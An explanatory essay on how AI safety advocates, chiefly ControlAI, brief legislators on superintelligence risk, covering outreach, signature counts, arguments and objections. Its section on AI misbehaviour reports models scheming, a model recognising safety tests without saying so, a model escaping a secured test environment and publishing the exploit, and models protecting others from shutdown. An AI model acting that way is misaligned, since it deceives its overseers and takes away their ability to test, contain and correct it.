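# How AI safety groups brief legislators on the risks of superintelligence

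## Who briefs legislators about AI, and why

A briefing campaign is an organised effort to meet many legislators privately, explain one issue to them, and ask each of them to act on it. Advocates for many causes run such campaigns. Since 2023, AI safety groups have used them to warn lawmakers that future AI systems could kill everyone.

The best documented case comes from the UK. In autumn 2024 ControlAI, a small non-profit, began asking parliamentarians for meetings. García Martínez, in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, recalls that the group had no insider contacts in Parliament. ControlAI (2026) says it began with cold outreach to all UK lawmakers. Those who agreed to meet got a briefing of about 45 minutes on why AI might cause human extinction. The staff then asked them to publicly support, by name, a short statement that acknowledges the risk and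 calls for binding regulation. More than 125 have done so.

### Superintelligence and the 2023 statement

Superintelligence, which campaigners also call artificial superintelligence or ASI, means AI far more capable than humans across nearly all tasks. Definitions differ on how capable the AI must be. ControlAI's *Superintelligent AI*, the front page of its website, describes AI more powerful than any individual, company or nation. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill they introduced in the US Congress in September 2026, uses a lower threshold. It includes any system that matches human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Anyone who supports a "ban on superintelligence" should know which definition it uses, because a law that used the bill's definition would cover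 much weaker systems.

Extinction risk is the chance that advanced AI causes the death of all humans. Campaigners begin their argument with how companies build these systems. Engineers train a model on data instead of writing its behaviour line by line, and they cannot yet tell what the result will do by inspecting it. ControlAI's *Response to Office of Science and Technology Policy RFI* (2025), a submission to the US government, adds that AI companies intend to hand much of AI research over to AI systems, after which no company or country would control what came next. A system that outmatched every human institution and had aims its makers never intended might then be impossible to correct or switch off. Experts disagree especially about this last step, and ControlAI's own leaders acknowledge that some think developers could build superintelligence safely.

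Advocates usually support their warnings to lawmakers by citing a one-sentence statement that the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, published on 30 May 2023. Its signatories declared that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and placed that risk alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Fortune (2023) counted over 300 names at release. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among them Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, and the heads of three leading AI companies: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Meta's leaders did not sign. The organisers confirmed each signature by email or personal contact.

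The sentence is useful to campaigners because its signatories include people building the technology. However, it gives no probability, date or policy, and it does not mention superintelligence. A lawmaker can tell from Altman's signature that he regards extinction as a risk worth reducing, but not whether he would accept a ban. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* gives its purpose as opening up discussion and creating "common knowledge" of how many experts are worried. Common knowledge means that people know something and also know that others know it. ControlAI later built its work with legislators on the same idea.

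### Legislators and their offices

In the UK, Members of Parliament (MPs) each represent a constituency in the House of Commons, and peers sit in the House of Lords, the unelected upper chamber. The Scottish Parliament, the Welsh Senedd and the Northern Ireland Assembly are devolved legislatures, with power over matters Westminster has passed down to them.

MPs usually have three to five staff, many of whom work mainly on constituents' problems, according to García Martínez (2025) in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*. Members of devolved legislatures usually have two to four. Peers often have fewer, and some have none. Hardly any office can spare someone to study AI. García Martínez estimates that 80–85% of the parliamentarians in those early meetings were only somewhat familiar with the technology, mostly from occasionally using a chatbot for tasks like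 drafting a speech. This is one briefer's impression of the people who agreed to meet, not a survey of Parliament, but it is consistent with how few staff they have.

UK legislators have few staff, so a private briefing on AI matters more to them than its length suggests. It may be the longest time a member ever spends on the subject in one sitting. The shortage of staff also makes it hard for the member to check what the briefer said.

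A congressional office in Washington has a larger staff than a UK parliamentarian's, and its members divide policy areas between them and often take meetings in the legislator's place. By ControlAI's own count, parliamentarians personally attended 126 of the 140 introductory briefings that García Martínez gave in the UK up to February 2026. In the US, over five months and with roughly one employee, the group met 18 members of Congress and more than 90 congressional offices, according to Miotti, Amadori and Alfour in *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget*. Most of those conversations must have been with staffers. The three write that they are unsure how often even a much larger team would get past the staff to the member.

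### ControlAI and the Direct Institutional Plan

Andrea Miotti founded ControlAI in October 2023 and is its chief executive. In its first year the group wrote recommendations for the UK government's AI summit at Bletchley Park, criticised the draft EU AI Act and campaigned against deepfakes. At the end of 2024 it dropped everything except extinction risk from superintelligence. Miotti and colleagues now regard staff time spent on job losses or autonomous weapons as a failure.

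The organisation had fewer than 15 people in 2025, many of them junior. In the US it is a 501(c)(4), a non-profit that can lobby extensively but whose donors get no tax deduction. In the UK it is a non-profit without charitable status. It also works in Canada and Germany, and says it has briefed more than 400 lawmakers across the four countries. Ishual, an employee who was previously a safety scientist in Bengio's research group, gave a good part of those briefings, and reports in *You (yes You) might secretly be really good at xrisk advocacy!* (2026) having briefed over 135 Canadian lawmakers since July 2025.

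ControlAI seeks an international prohibition on developing superintelligence. Its published strategy, *The Direct Institutional Plan*, has two steps. The first is to design policies against superintelligence and the technologies that lead to it, such as automated AI research. The second is to inform every relevant person in the democratic process, including lawmakers, civil servants and journalists, and persuade them to take a stance on those policies. Anyone may carry out the plan. ControlAI's *How to Help* explains how citizens can find and approach officials, and offers a call with advice to anyone who has contacted more than five.

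Miotti and colleagues begin with legislators because legislators can put pressure on the executive branch, which would have to negotiate the ban. They argue that executives rarely take a bold position unprompted, but respond to colleagues, advisers, the press, voters and legislatures. Legislatures can withhold money or, in a parliamentary system, bring a government down. Anyone who wants the executive to act therefore has to persuade the people who influence it.

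A ban would slow the improvement of general-purpose AI. Countries that joined would give up economic and military advantages, and would have to reward or punish the states that stayed out. Miotti and colleagues argue that a vague dislike of AI won't persuade any government to accept this, and that officials who only partly understand the danger will settle for inadequate measures. Awareness therefore has to come first, specifically of the risk of extinction, and it has to be widespread because a government can ignore a demand from one faction.

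They then claim that this awareness is missing because nobody has told the people concerned. They write that, across more than 300 meetings with lawmakers, most of the lawmakers had never had anyone explain extinction risk to them and had never heard of the 2023 statement. They blame the experts. Their main example is Altman, who had once written that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. When a US senator asked whether that remark had been about jobs, Altman talked about employment and did not correct the misunderstanding.

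The last step is to get lawmakers to take a public stance by adding their names to a list. Others can't see a lawmaker's agreement in a private meeting, but a public signature is, in García Martínez's words, a "tangible, verifiable signal" that the person understands the issue and wants others to know it. Each signature should also make the next one easier to get, because lawmakers take less risk in signing when they see a colleague's name. The organisation can also track the number of signatures. Miotti and colleagues compare the whole process to a sales funnel, and say that a new graduate can take one stage and work on increasing the share of people who move on to the next.

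ControlAI's *Designing the DIP* contrasts briefing legislators with what others worried about AI have done. It says that organisations that test models for dangerous behaviour, such as METR, hand their findings to a company or government and hope that it acts. Open Philanthropy, a large funder, has paid to place sympathetic people in AI companies and government, a strategy that ControlAI considers undemocratic and hard to expand because the number of influential posts is limited. The criticism of the testers has some force, but it also applies to ControlAI, whose briefings rely on someone else to act. Miotti and colleagues accept that no single non-profit could negotiate or enforce a ban.

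ControlAI's claim that nobody had genuinely tried the direct approach is too strong as well. García Martínez quotes an American advocate, writing as Mass_Driver, who was visiting congressional offices in December 2024, when the UK campaign had barely begun. The same advocate supports the point about legislators' ignorance, reporting that one member of the House of Representatives did not know that humans cannot simply read the workings of a large language model.

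### What has to be true for the plan to work

The plan depends first on lawmakers holding back because they don't know about the danger. If they doubt the danger, or think the benefits of AI outweigh it, a clear explanation will move fewer of them. Miotti and colleagues answer that extinction is unlike ordinary political disputes, where each side spends heavily to beat the other, because it would kill everyone and almost nobody wants to die. That is true, but it only settles the matter among people who already think the risk is substantial. A minister who puts the chance at one in a million and hopes for new medicines and a stronger army has an ordinary political disagreement with ControlAI. Miotti and colleagues concede something close to this when they say that countries' interests align as long as the risk is significant.

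It also depends on awareness leading to action that requires sacrifice. Signing a statement takes a minute and commits the signatory to no vote, while the ban would require governments to give up a technology that many of them count on for growth. A legislator could sincerely sign the statement and still balk at the ban, so a long list of names is weak evidence of how a parliament would act when faced with giving up that growth.

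Miotti and colleagues put their own chance of success at about 10% with a budget of $50 million a year, and about 30% with $500 million. They describe the figures as mostly gut feeling, and they list what must go right:

- ControlAI keeps a good internal culture while growing very fast.
- Its methods keep working at the larger scale, and the money keeps coming if a treaty takes years.
- Extinction risk becomes one of the ten most prominent issues in the US and in two or three other major countries.
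- The governments that take up the ban act on a sound understanding of the danger, without the debate drifting to something else.
- The US and China conclude that a ban serves their interests, or else the countries that do join are strong enough to deter the rest.

Briefings can contribute directly to the third and fourth of these. They have much less bearing on the last, which is probably the hardest.

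### Testimony, protest and lobbying

Legislators also hear about AI through expert testimony, where a committee picks the witnesses and questions them on the record, and a rival expert can contradict them. In a briefing, the advocates choose whom to approach, and no opponent is present. Briefings can lead to testimony. Miotti and the Future of Life Institute's Max Tegmark testified at Canadian parliamentary hearings on AI, which ControlAI credits to its earlier briefings. Researchers also brief politicians without running a campaign. *What Evidence Week Taught Us About Engaging with Parliament* (Wymes, 2026) describes an event where Oxford academics, invited by the organisers, gave MPs and peers quick sessions on the UK's access to advanced AI.

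Groups that use street protests to put public pressure on politicians also brief them directly. PauseAI, best known for its demonstrations, sent MPs a written briefing in 2025. Parallel Parliament's *AI Safety* (2025) reproduces a December debate in which an MP thanked two people from PauseAI for help preparing and urged colleagues to read the briefing.

Paid lobbying is the hardest to separate from briefing. ControlAI's staff are paid to ask legislators to support regulation, which most people would call lobbying. Unlike a technology company's lobbyists, they have no product to protect. Several parliamentarians and staffers told García Martínez that technology firms often lobbied them about the benefits of AI, and that it was refreshing to meet someone who wanted to discuss the risks.

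In the US several organisations put the case about advanced AI to Congress or draft proposals for it. ethanelasky (2026), in *On exporting agency to Washington, DC*, names three competing proposals: a draft from ControlAI, a treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and the Responsible AI Act, a bill that the Center for AI Policy wrote before it closed in 2025. The main groups still at work are:

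- **ControlAI's US arm**, which ControlAI describes as strictly non-partisan. Connor Leahy directs it.
- **The Center for AI Safety Action Fund**, the advocacy partner of the body that published the 2023 statement. In the Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *Statement on the Center for AI Safety’s Superintelligence Strategy paper*, its director presents superintelligence as a question of national security.
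- **The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI)**, a research organisation that now proposes an international treaty.
- **The Future of Life Institute**, a non-profit known for open letters in which scientists warn about AI.

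## Getting the meeting

At the start of ControlAI's UK campaign, García Martínez, the economist who leads the group's work with parliamentarians, looked for members who already took an interest in AI. This helped, but it was slow and reached few people.

So she wrote to the others as well. A cold email takes almost no effort to send, and more parliamentarians accepted than she had expected. She thinks this was because the briefing saved overstretched offices from doing the research themselves.

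When nobody answered, she kept writing. She reasons that busy members reply to whatever is at the top of the inbox at the right moment, so she does not treat silence after one or two emails as a refusal. She keeps her reminders friendly and never complains about a slow reply. She reports that nobody has been angry with her and a few people have thanked her. This is weak evidence that members welcome the reminders, because by her own account parliamentarians are too polite to tell an advocate that a meeting wasted their time, and a member who resents a fifth email can delete it without complaining.

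At the end of each meeting, she tries to ask whether a colleague might also be interested. She then contacts the colleague herself, and goes back for an introduction if she has trouble getting through. She considers a willingness to make introductions one of the few reliable signs that a briefing went well. She also learns members' names in advance, and has gotten some meetings by greeting someone by name when they happened to meet in the lobby.

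Sometimes only a staffer will agree to meet. A staffer can't sign the campaign statement for the member, but García Martínez considers these meetings the best place to try out a new argument. Staffers have to pass on what they hear, so they ask more questions than their bosses, admit what they haven't understood and say directly what works. The campaign also loses little if the argument fails.

Staff are less reliable at predicting what members will do. When ControlAI first showed its statement to several staffers and MPs, they agreed that nobody would sign a text containing the word "extinction". The group kept the word, and more than 100 parliamentarians signed. García Martínez now asks how many people gave a piece of advice, and wants far more evidence for changing a central message than a minor one.

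### The 140 briefings

García Martínez held more than 150 meetings with parliamentarians and their teams between September 2024 and February 2026. Of these, 140 were introductory briefings, and the rest were follow-up meetings about particular initiatives. Usually two ControlAI staff attended. Parliamentarians attended 126 of the introductory briefings in person, and the other 14 were with parliamentarians' staff only. MPs accounted for 42% of the 140 briefings, peers for 35% and members of the devolved legislatures for 22%.

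Those shares work out at roughly 59 MPs, 49 peers and 31 devolved members. ControlAI therefore reached about one in eleven of the 650 MPs, one in nine of the 279 people who then sat in the devolved legislatures, and a smaller fraction of the Lords, which has more than 800 members. The devolved members, whom it reached at the highest rate, cannot vote on the UK-wide regulation that the statement calls for.

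By mid-May 2025, García Martínez had briefed just over 70 parliamentarians, split almost evenly between MPs, peers and devolved members, and had held eight more meetings with staff alone. The devolved share fell from nearly a third to 22% by the following February, so most of the later meetings must have been at Westminster. MPs accounted for the largest share of those.

All of these figures are García Martínez's own tally. Outsiders can't easily check them, because the government publishes ministers' meetings but backbench MPs don't have to disclose theirs. The most detailed outside assessment, which lgonza and a co-author wrote in 2026, also relies on figures from ControlAI. Both writers belong to Torchbearer Community, which some ControlAI staff founded and which works with ControlAI. They disclose this and say that ControlAI had the chance to comment on their draft.

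The biggest gap is that García Martínez does not say how many parliamentarians she contacted, how many replied, or how many declined. If ControlAI wrote to every legislator in the UK, as it says, it approached more than 1,700 people and about 7% of them turned up in person. If it wrote to only 400, the figure would be over 30%. A group copying the campaign would need to know which figure is closer to the truth, because the lower rate would mean sending several times as many emails to get the same number of meetings. Even if the UK rate was low, a higher one may be possible, since Ishual, working alone, has briefed nearly a third of Canada's roughly 428 federal legislators.

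She also doesn't say how many of the 140 meetings came from cold emails, how many from introductions, and how many, if any, from constituents' letters. There is also no count of how many reminders a typical meeting took, so the "low-cost" label for cold outreach accounts for sending one email but not for the hours spent chasing replies.

The people who agreed to meet probably weren't typical of Parliament. They had 45 minutes to spare and were curious enough about AI to take the meeting, and some may already have been worried. Any success rate among them, including the share who signed, is therefore likely to be higher than it would be in a random sample of members. Randomised experiments on who gets access to legislators can deal with this problem, but ControlAI was running a campaign and invited everyone it could.

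### Emails from constituents

ControlAI also gets members of the public to write to their representatives. The page about its UK work has a tool people can use to tell their MP that superintelligence worries them and ask for a law prohibiting its development. The group can draw on a mailing list of more than 200,000 people, about a quarter of them in the UK and the rest in the US.

*ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report* (Miotti, posting as Andrea, 2026) counts more than 160,000 messages to lawmakers in the UK and the US from over 30,000 people, or about five each. According to lgonza, UK subscribers have sent a little over 10,000 emails, so the great majority of the messages probably went to American legislators. Divided evenly, the UK emails would come to about 15 for each MP.

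lgonza and the co-author estimate that these emails alone persuaded between 5 and 10 parliamentarians to sign. That is one signature for every 1,000 to 2,000 emails, and at most 8% of the 125 signatories that the campaign had by May 2026. They add that the emailing grew mainly in the second half of 2025 and does not explain most of the recruitment.

ControlAI gives constituents more credit on its front page, where it tells visitors that lawmakers support the campaign "in part" because of thousands of messages from people like them. Both accounts could be right. An MP who would never sign because of an email might still remember it when ControlAI's next invitation arrives, and García Martínez believes that constituents' emails made the issue more prominent and helped MPs to engage. ControlAI's totals can't confirm this because they don't distinguish between MPs who agreed to a meeting after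 hearing from constituents and MPs who agreed without hearing from any. Field experiments on constituent mail are therefore a better guide to what such emails can do.

The emails may have influenced MPs, but they can't explain much of the support in the Lords, because peers have no constituents. Peers make up nearly half of the 93 signatories from Westminster.

### Did support spread by itself?

García Martínez describes three phases of growth in support. The first 10 or so supporters were the hardest to win, because the team had to keep rewriting its explanation and could not point hesitant parliamentarians to colleagues who already backed the team. The number then grew steadily to 40 or 50 because the team gave more briefings. After that, she writes, each new supporter took less effort. Existing supporters introduced colleagues, and meetings became easier to get. By February 2026 she thought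 the message was spreading "faster and faster".

If she is right, a briefing campaign has to do the slow work only once in each parliament. Andrea likewise predicts that the effects of raising public awareness will compound faster as ControlAI reaches more people. This is also relevant to ControlAI's fundraising, since a campaign that speeds up by itself costs less per supporter as it grows.

Counts of signatories from different dates allow a rough test. The earliest count is on ControlAI's *Our Campaign* page, which was online by early March 2025. ControlAI (2025) announced another count in a social media post when Lord Goldsmith signed, and Hersey (2025), in *More than 100 UK lawmakers call for AI regulation*, reported in the trade press that the total had passed 100. lgonza and Fortune (2026) give the later counts.

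| Date | Signatories | Average gain per month since the previous count | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early March 2025 | 24 | 6 to 8, counting from November or December 2024 | ControlAI |
| 11 November 2025 | 90 | about 8 | ControlAI |
| 9 December 2025 | just over 100 | about 11 | Hersey |
| 5 May 2026 | 125 | about 5 | lgonza |
| 30 July 2026 | more than 125 | little visible growth | Fortune |

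The campaign gained its first 24 supporters at about 4 a month if one counts from September 2024, when García Martínez started asking for support. If one counts from November, when she says the systematic briefings began, the monthly rate is nearly the same as for the next 66 supporters, which fits her account of a slow start less well. lgonza and the co-author count from December, which leaves out the hardest weeks.

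Growth did pick up towards the end of 2025. In early November ControlAI went from 85 to 90 supporters in less than a week, and it passed 100 a month later. But there are no counts between March and November, so the table can't show whether the change came at 40 or 50 supporters, as García Martínez says, or much later. The faster period also lasts only four weeks, and a campaign approaching a round number that newspapers will report has a good reason to chase undecided members.

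After December, the campaign gained supporters about half as fast. Miotti had told The Epoch Times, in *More than 100 UK Lawmakers Back Call for Regulations on Advanced AI*, that "more are joining every week", and this remained true until May, with a little over one new supporter a week. At the end of July, Fortune still put the number of supporters at more than 125, as did ControlAI's own website in August.

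García Martínez had more than signatures in mind when she wrote that the message was accelerating. Her evidence was that MPs had called for a prohibition in debates and newspaper articles, and that peers had questioned ministers about superintelligence. Existing supporters can become more active while few new ones join, so her description may fit what members did in Parliament that winter even though it doesn't fit the growth in signatures.

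Her claim that each signature took less work over time has better support. By mid-May 2025, about a third of the 70 or so parliamentarians she had briefed had signed, or roughly 25. Some others may have signed without meeting her, but even if the true total was 40, the list gained at least 60 names over the next nine months, when it grew to more than 100. She personally briefed fewer than 56 more parliamentarians in that period. Her colleagues may have given a few briefings without her, but lgonza and the co-author put the whole UK campaign at only a little over 160 meetings by May 2026. Even if every newly briefed member had signed, the briefings would not have produced all the new names.

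Some of the extra signatories were probably people García Martínez had briefed earlier who took months to decide. Others signed without a briefing. ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* invites MPs and peers who want to appear as supporters to send the group a short email, and García Martínez reports that supporters' public statements brought in people ControlAI had never contacted. Based on her account, we would expect some members to sign because a trusted colleague had.

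However, constituents were also sending more emails in the same months. García Martínez herself points to sexualised deepfakes, which made some parliamentarians doubt that existing law was adequate, and to how fast AI was entering daily life. Each of these would have made a member readier to sign whether or not a colleague had signed. ControlAI would have to publish what prompted each signature to separate these influences.

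The slowdown in 2026 has more than one possible cause too. The members easiest to persuade may already have signed. Well over 90% of UK legislators had not, but the campaign may have been running out of people its existing supporters could bring in. Or ControlAI may have been recruiting less. García Martínez briefed more than 70 parliamentarians in roughly the first six months of systematic work and fewer than 56 in the following nine, and she writes that conversations had moved on to policy, especially the case for a prohibition. By then, most of the group's new briefings were in other countries. Its total across all countries rose from 279 lawmakers in March 2026 to more than 400 by August, with few of the additions in the UK.

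## What is said in the briefing

ControlAI has published advice on briefing lawmakers but no script, and its staff adapt each conversation to the person they are meeting. García Martínez recommends starting with the 2023 statement, and she explains how developers build AI before she mentions systems that deceive people. Polls, press cuttings and a comparison with other dangerous industries have no fixed place.

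García Martínez does not rush to any of this. She once turned down an MP's offer of coffee because the queue was long and the meeting was already late. Her colleague accepted, and told her afterwards that an advocate who only has time for talking points looks like a salesperson who will leave once the deal is done. She now accepts when an MP offers her coffee.

### Other people's warnings come first

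García Martínez opens by quoting the 2023 statement and showing parliamentarians the list of signatories. If she opened by saying herself that AI might cause human extinction, they would ask how, and she doesn't think a policy adviser at a non-profit has the standing to answer convincingly. She explains who Hinton and Bengio are and points out the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Parliamentarians sometimes remark that even Bill Gates is there. Some are uncomfortable that the people building the technology signed. She tells them she felt the same and asked herself what was worrying these people, and she uses the rest of the briefing to answer that question.

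Written out, this is an appeal to authority:

1. Many of the people who know AI best, including some who make money from it, have said publicly that it might cause human extinction.
2. Someone who isn't a specialist should take a warning seriously when it comes from people who know the subject, especially if the warning could cost them something.
3. A lawmaker should therefore take the risk of extinction seriously.

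Citing experts is a fair way to get legislators' attention, since they also rely on experts about vaccines and flood defences. But the statement proposes no policy, so the argument gives them no reason yet to favour regulation, let alone a ban.

A list of signatories also can't show how many others would have refused to sign. In a House of Lords debate on 29 January 2026, Lord Tarassenko, an Oxford engineer, reminded peers that a minority of experts, such as Yann LeCun, think superintelligence is a long way off (Hansard, 2026). Lord Strasburger offered better evidence of expert worry, citing a 2022 survey in which, he said, a majority of AI researchers gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction. A survey can reach sceptics as well as the worried, though it includes only those who reply. Gates is not an AI researcher, so if his is the name people notice, some of the list's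 effect comes from his fame.

ControlAI's leaders know that the appeal is becoming less persuasive. Politicians expect anyone who fears the end of humanity to keep talking about it, and Miotti and colleagues report that having signed a statement once sounds "weak and almost fake" to politicians. In *The spectre haunting the AI safety community*, Alfour (2026) writes that he shares the 2023 statement more than any other piece of evidence, but that the people involved have become less explicit since. A lawmaker could fairly ask why company heads keep building something they think might kill everyone. Lord Hunt of Kings Heath, who opened the January debate, said that each company feels compelled to move faster because its competitors do. This explains why frightened executives keep building, but not why they would stop talking about the danger.

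García Martínez cites official sources for the narrower claim that people might lose control of AI. They are the International AI Safety Report of 2025, which Bengio led, and a speech that Peter Kyle, then the UK's technology secretary, gave in Munich the same year. Kyle said that losing control of advanced AI "would be catastrophic", which a Labour MP will find hard to call a fringe view.

### How developers build AI, and how it misbehaves

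García Martínez begins her explanation with the phrase "AI is grown, not built". Staff know only slightly more about AI than the parliamentarians they work for, and both like having somewhere to ask "silly questions". Some assume that if a system behaves badly, an engineer told it to. García Martínez says parliamentarians were very surprised to learn that nobody programs a model to deceive its users or resist shutdown, and that such behaviour comes from training.

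To make the point memorable, she quotes Amodei, who said in a podcast that we now understand "maybe" 3% of how these systems work. Nobody has defined what understanding 100% would mean, so the number is a figure of speech for "very little". Lord Clement-Jones left out the "maybe" in the January debate, when he told peers that Amodei admits we understand only 3%.

Something isn't dangerous just because people don't understand how it works. Doctors recommend paracetamol because trials show what it does to patients, although scientists still argue about how it relieves pain. Developers can also test how an AI model behaves, but the tests are less reassuring if the model can recognise them. *AI Safety Briefing* (Torres, 2026), a handout for meetings with American lawmakers, gives a better reason for worry than the 3% figure when it reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview recognised 29%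 of its safety audits as tests without saying so.

Briefers then explain the difference between tools and agents. A tool does something when a person uses it, while an agent works towards a goal over many steps with little instruction, so it can do damage before anyone checks. This difference affects what kind of law would help. Baroness Lloyd, the minister who answered the January debate, said that the UK regulates most AI at the point of use, through existing regulators. That approach suits tools, because a regulator can hold the user responsible. If a system acts on its own, rules for users may come too late, and there is a case for regulating how companies develop it. In the same debate, the Bishop of Hereford said that many in the industry worry less about focused tools than about an intelligence that can devise its own goals.

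García Martínez brings up evidence of misbehaviour only after this groundwork. In 2025 her main example was an experiment published the previous December by Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception. The experiment showed that leading models were capable of scheming, which means covertly pursuing a goal that the people in charge would not accept. García Martínez explains that to scheme, a machine only has to infer, correctly, that what its developer intended is not the best way to reach its goal. Some listeners think it would also have to be conscious or evil.

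Torres tells other advocates to keep their examples current, and by April 2026 her own list of incidents included nothing from 2024. The first item on the list was an early version of Mythos Preview that escaped from a secured test environment and then, without being asked, posted details of the exploit on public websites. The list also included a study in which models acted to prevent other models from being shut down, and a UK government-funded review of more than 180,000 transcripts that found 698 real-world cases of deception or covert action.

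The transcripts are harder to dismiss than an experiment designed to bring out scheming, because the behaviour occurred in ordinary use, but they amount to fewer than one case in 250. Together the incidents show that developers can't reliably prevent such behaviour today. To accept the argument about extinction, a lawmaker also has to believe that much more capable systems will misbehave in similar ways and that nobody will be able to stop them. García Martínez correctly presents this last part as an extrapolation.

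### Polls and press cuttings

Parliamentarians have many other issues to deal with, so García Martínez also tries to show them that voters care about this one. In a YouGov poll for ControlAI, 79% of people in the UK supported creating an AI regulator, and 87% wanted developers to have to prove that their systems are safe before release. She usually brings recent articles, and parliamentarians ask to keep them more often than not. Torres's press clippings include a Guardian report about ControlAI's own campaign, so British parliamentarians' signatures are now used to persuade American legislators.

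The polls show that regulation is popular, but not that voters fear extinction. Research by the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing veterans who now work on AI safety, found that the public ranks existential risk lowest among its concerns about AI, after job losses and the impact on human relationships (Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). People also readily support safety rules when a poll question mentions no drawback. Torres quotes a more useful result from a 2025 Gallup poll, in which 80% of Americans supported safety rules even if they slowed AI development. The YouGov figures are not enough for an MP to conclude that constituents want a ban on superintelligence.

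### Bridges, drugs and aircraft

The briefers then ask why AI should escape the rules that other dangerous industries follow. García Martínez sets the argument out formally:

- **P1:** AI is comparable to other high-risk sectors.
- **P2:** High-risk sectors have to meet strict safety standards.
- **C:** AI should therefore have to meet strict safety standards too.

Engineers must show that a bridge can bear several times the maximum load they expect. Drug companies test a medicine in several phases before a regulator approves it, and aviation authorities certify an aircraft before it carries passengers. García Martínez says that anyone who rejects the conclusion has to argue either that the existing standards are excessive or that AI is too different. She is wary of dwelling on the examples because they take time away from discussing AI.

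Strictly, the argument goes from what the law requires to what it should require, so it also needs a premise that the existing standards are justified. Few parliamentarians would dispute that premise. They are more likely to dispute P1, that AI is a high-risk sector. Someone who thinks of AI as office software won't accept P1, so the comparison depends on the earlier part of the briefing having convinced them that AI could kill everyone.

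The comparison with other regulated products also makes the proposed standard sound more ordinary than it is. Regulators can test bridges and aircraft because engineers have studied many failures and know what to look for. Nobody has built a superintelligence, and no accepted test would show that one was safe. A law that demanded proof of safety would in effect ban superintelligence until somebody devised such a test. ControlAI wants a ban, so this isn't a problem for the group. But an MP who imagines something like the medicines regulator could agree to the principle without noticing that it amounts to a ban.

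The comparison also has critics among people who worry about AI. One of them, commenting online on Nate Soares of MIRI's essay *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), objects to the claim that AI companies violate normal standards of risk management. The critic writes that there is no normal standard when the future of humanity is at stake, and that it would have been just as silly to invoke one when deciding whether Britain should join the Second World War.

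This criticism is partly right. Lord Strasburger told the Lords that even a 1% risk would be unthinkable in aviation. But a country that refuses to build superintelligence is still in danger if another country builds it, unlike a passenger who refuses to board a dangerous plane. Governments therefore have to consider what other countries will do, and aviation rules offer little help with that. In response, ControlAI proposes an international ban, which requires a separate argument from the one about bridges.

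### Something the lawmaker can do

Halfway through one briefing, a parliamentarian stopped García Martínez and asked what to do about all this, saying, "I can go home very aware and still not know what to do." An MP knows whom to call about a familiar problem, such as a bus service that doesn't get constituents to work, but superintelligence is overwhelming by comparison, and no single member can do much about it. García Martínez has since mentioned possible next steps earlier in the conversation so that the listener doesn't become discouraged.

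Advocates mainly ask members to publicly sign the campaign statement. Members can also introduce colleagues or sponsor an event in Parliament. Alfour thinks advocates have to work out a separate action for each legislator because most have so little power on their own. He considers this one of the hardest parts of the work.

For policy discussions, García Martínez advises advocates to decide beforehand what is essential and what they would give up. For example, someone who thinks either a carbon tax or a trading scheme could work should be willing to accept the one they like less. She compares this to a builder seeking planning permission, who shouldn't lose the permit by insisting on a particular windowsill.

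### Objections and replies

Some parliamentarians suspect that company heads are exaggerating the danger to attract investment. García Martínez replies that Hinton and Bengio warn of it too, that Hinton left Google to speak out, and that some employees were willing to forfeit millions of dollars in shares to do the same. This is her best reply because it shows that people with no product to sell believe the warning, although they could still be wrong. Miotti and colleagues add that Anthropic's head of growth has said the company constantly adjusts its communications to be "softer", which would be odd if talk of extinction were good for business.

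Another parliamentarian said that if a company's AI posed unacceptable risks, "the board will stop it". García Martínez suggests asking whether boards always prevent harm. Most people see that they don't, but the parliamentarian could reply that boards usually do, and García Martínez's question doesn't answer that. It would be better to point out that directors answer for their own company, while the damage would fall on everyone, and that a cautious board has no power over a reckless competitor.

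In *Meeting Cheat Sheet*, which turns ControlAI's advice into notes for a half-hour meeting, Torres replies that OpenAI's board tried to slow down and lost within days. That isn't quite accurate. In November 2023 the board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it, and he was back within a week. The episode does show that a board can have the formal power to remove a chief executive and still fail to keep them out.

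Many people had found chatbots unimpressive. A staffer told García Martínez that ChatGPT was "only good for chicken recipes, and not even very good ones!" She responds with real examples of worrying behaviour, but admits that they help only partly. She jokes that a robot doing a backflip is more persuasive than any polished pitch. The objection is much easier to answer now. Torres's handout for lawmakers says that AI has found thousands of previously unknown security flaws in widely used software and solved open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. A lawmaker convinced by such achievements that AI is powerful may still expect people to stay in control of it, so the briefer also needs the evidence of misbehaviour.

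Others were defeatist, asking how anyone could manage something as powerful as this when nobody has managed to get videos of suicides off the internet. García Martínez answers "exactly" and argues that nobody can uninvent a technology after its release, so the time to act is now. Baroness Foster made a similar point about social media in the January debate. This is a good argument for acting early, but it doesn't answer the objection that governments can't control technology companies, because acting early doesn't by itself make governments more capable.

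Torres could answer this objection better by pointing out that training the most advanced models takes specialised chips from a supply chain with a few choke points, so inspectors would have far less to watch than a social media regulator does. Lord Markham, however, told the Lords that superintelligence would take fewer resources to build than nuclear weapons and would be easier to hide. Which of them is right depends on how much computing power a dangerous system would need, so a lawmaker who raises the objection deserves an answer on that point.

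Torres's reply to "experts disagree" is the weakest. It has briefers tell lawmakers that experts put the risk between 10% and 50% and that none of them doubts the risk exists. This is wrong. In the discussion of Soares's essay, one participant recalls that Quintin Pope, a well-known critic of the case for AI doom, put the chance at around 1%, and another reports meeting other educated sceptics whose estimates are no higher. A lawmaker who learns this later will wonder whether the briefer got other things wrong.

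Miotti and colleagues make a more careful claim, that the only thing most experts agree on is that superintelligence won't kill us if we don't build it. The same is true of any invention, so the lawmaker still has to decide whether the danger is big enough to justify giving up the benefits.

### What the briefers think works

García Martínez avoids terms such as "AGI", "frontier systems" and "jailbreaking", or explains the ideas behind them. The Center for AI Safety's *How to discuss AI Risks* similarly recommends "human extinction" over "existential risk", and "keeping AIs under human control" over "AI alignment".

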